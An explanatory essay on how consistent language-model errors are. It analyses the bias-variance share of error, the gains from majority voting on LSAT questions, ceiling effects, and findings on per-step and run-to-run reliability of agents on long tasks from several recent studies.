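The wrong answers have become identical, as in Althoubi's results, but variance makes up a larger share of the error, as in Hägele and colleagues' results. A vote over many samples would also go from wrong to right. The two studies therefore measure different things, and their results don't conflict. The main figures in *The Hot Mess of AI* use a different definition of error, but Hägele and colleagues report similar results with squared error.

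As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The formula suggests a possible reason. On a hard question, a larger model may sometimes be right where a smaller one is almost always wrong, which raises the variance share even if its wrong answers match each other as often as the smaller model's do. On easy questions, a larger model may eliminate the errors that appear in only some runs, leaving mostly those that appear in every run.

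Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how many consistent errors remain, and it can rise while consistent and inconsistent errors both become rarer. The tasks they tested also mostly had clear right answers.

One experiment took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, averaging $E$ answers cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size and left the bias unchanged.

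### What a vote adds near the ceiling

A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three percentage points from a vote. Ku compared the first of five runs with a vote over all five on the same 1,037 LSAT questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| | One run | Vote over five | All five agree | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% | 64% |
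| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% | 44% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 41% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 97.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% | 23% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% | 7% |
| **R1 Distill Llama 8B** | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% | 14% |
| **R1 Distill 7B** | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% | 9% |

Voting added less than two points for the six stronger models and four to five points for the two small ones. GPT-5 made 28 errors in its first run, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong. The table therefore doesn't support Ku's conclusion that the stronger models' errors are "deterministic and resistant to sampling-based correction".

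But those first runs may have been unlucky. In another part of the study, single runs of GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all scored within 0.2 points of the vote, so the gain over a typical run is probably smaller than the one in the table.

The perfect score in Ku's title also depended on the run. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly on the LSAT from April 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. In the voting experiment, it got 75 right on its first run and 76 by voting. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77 with two of three prompts and 76 with the third. A model that gets each question right with probability 0.98 would score 77 about one time in five.

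### Recent models and long tasks

High accuracy on single runs can hide failures that matter to someone who needs a task done correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 136 families of four similar prompts, though prompts in a family can have different right answers.

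The top five models got 96% to 98% of single runs right, but their probability of getting all 16 runs right for a family, four for each prompt, averaged only 85.8%. Each model got at least one of the 16 runs right for every family, so the failures were not due to an inability to do a whole type of task.

If each run had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The higher figure of 85.8% means failures clustered in certain families. Nearly three quarters of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped less than it did with text.

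These rates aren't typical of simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly when working alone and without tools.

Long tasks create a similar problem within a single run. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes an $n$-step task with probability $p^n$. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if its per-step accuracy is 99%, and 90% of the time if it is 99.9%. A gain that looks negligible on single questions can therefore matter a great deal on long tasks.

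*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that reliability per step rises only loosely with model size, with a correlation of 0.36. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake. The formula would be too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its errors.

As tasks get longer, variation between runs can grow faster in stronger agents than in weaker ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls high variance growth "a signature of capability". The average success rate of the ten models it tested fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. The variance of the results at least doubled for the four models that did best on long tasks, but grew little or shrank for the other six.

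The ceiling effect would produce much the same pattern. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 94.9% of short tasks and 66.7% of very long ones, so its $s(1-s)$ rises from 0.048 to 0.222. Mistral Nemo, the weaker model, went from 53.5% to 8.1%. Its $s(1-s)$ falls from 0.249 to 0.074 because it fails almost every very long task, which makes its results more predictable.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. One of their measures averages $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, so an agent scores 1 if it either always succeeds or always fails at each task. A model with 95% average success can't score below 0.81, while one with 50% can score anything from 0 to 1, so higher accuracy should tend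 to raise the score even though the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy.

Their overall reliability score also covers whether agents take similar actions and use similar resources each time, cope with faults, and recognise when they are likely to fail. An agent could therefore finish tasks more consistently without scoring much higher overall.

Voting is also harder to apply to such tasks. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset it. Once a run has deleted a file or sent a payment, another run can't start from the same state.
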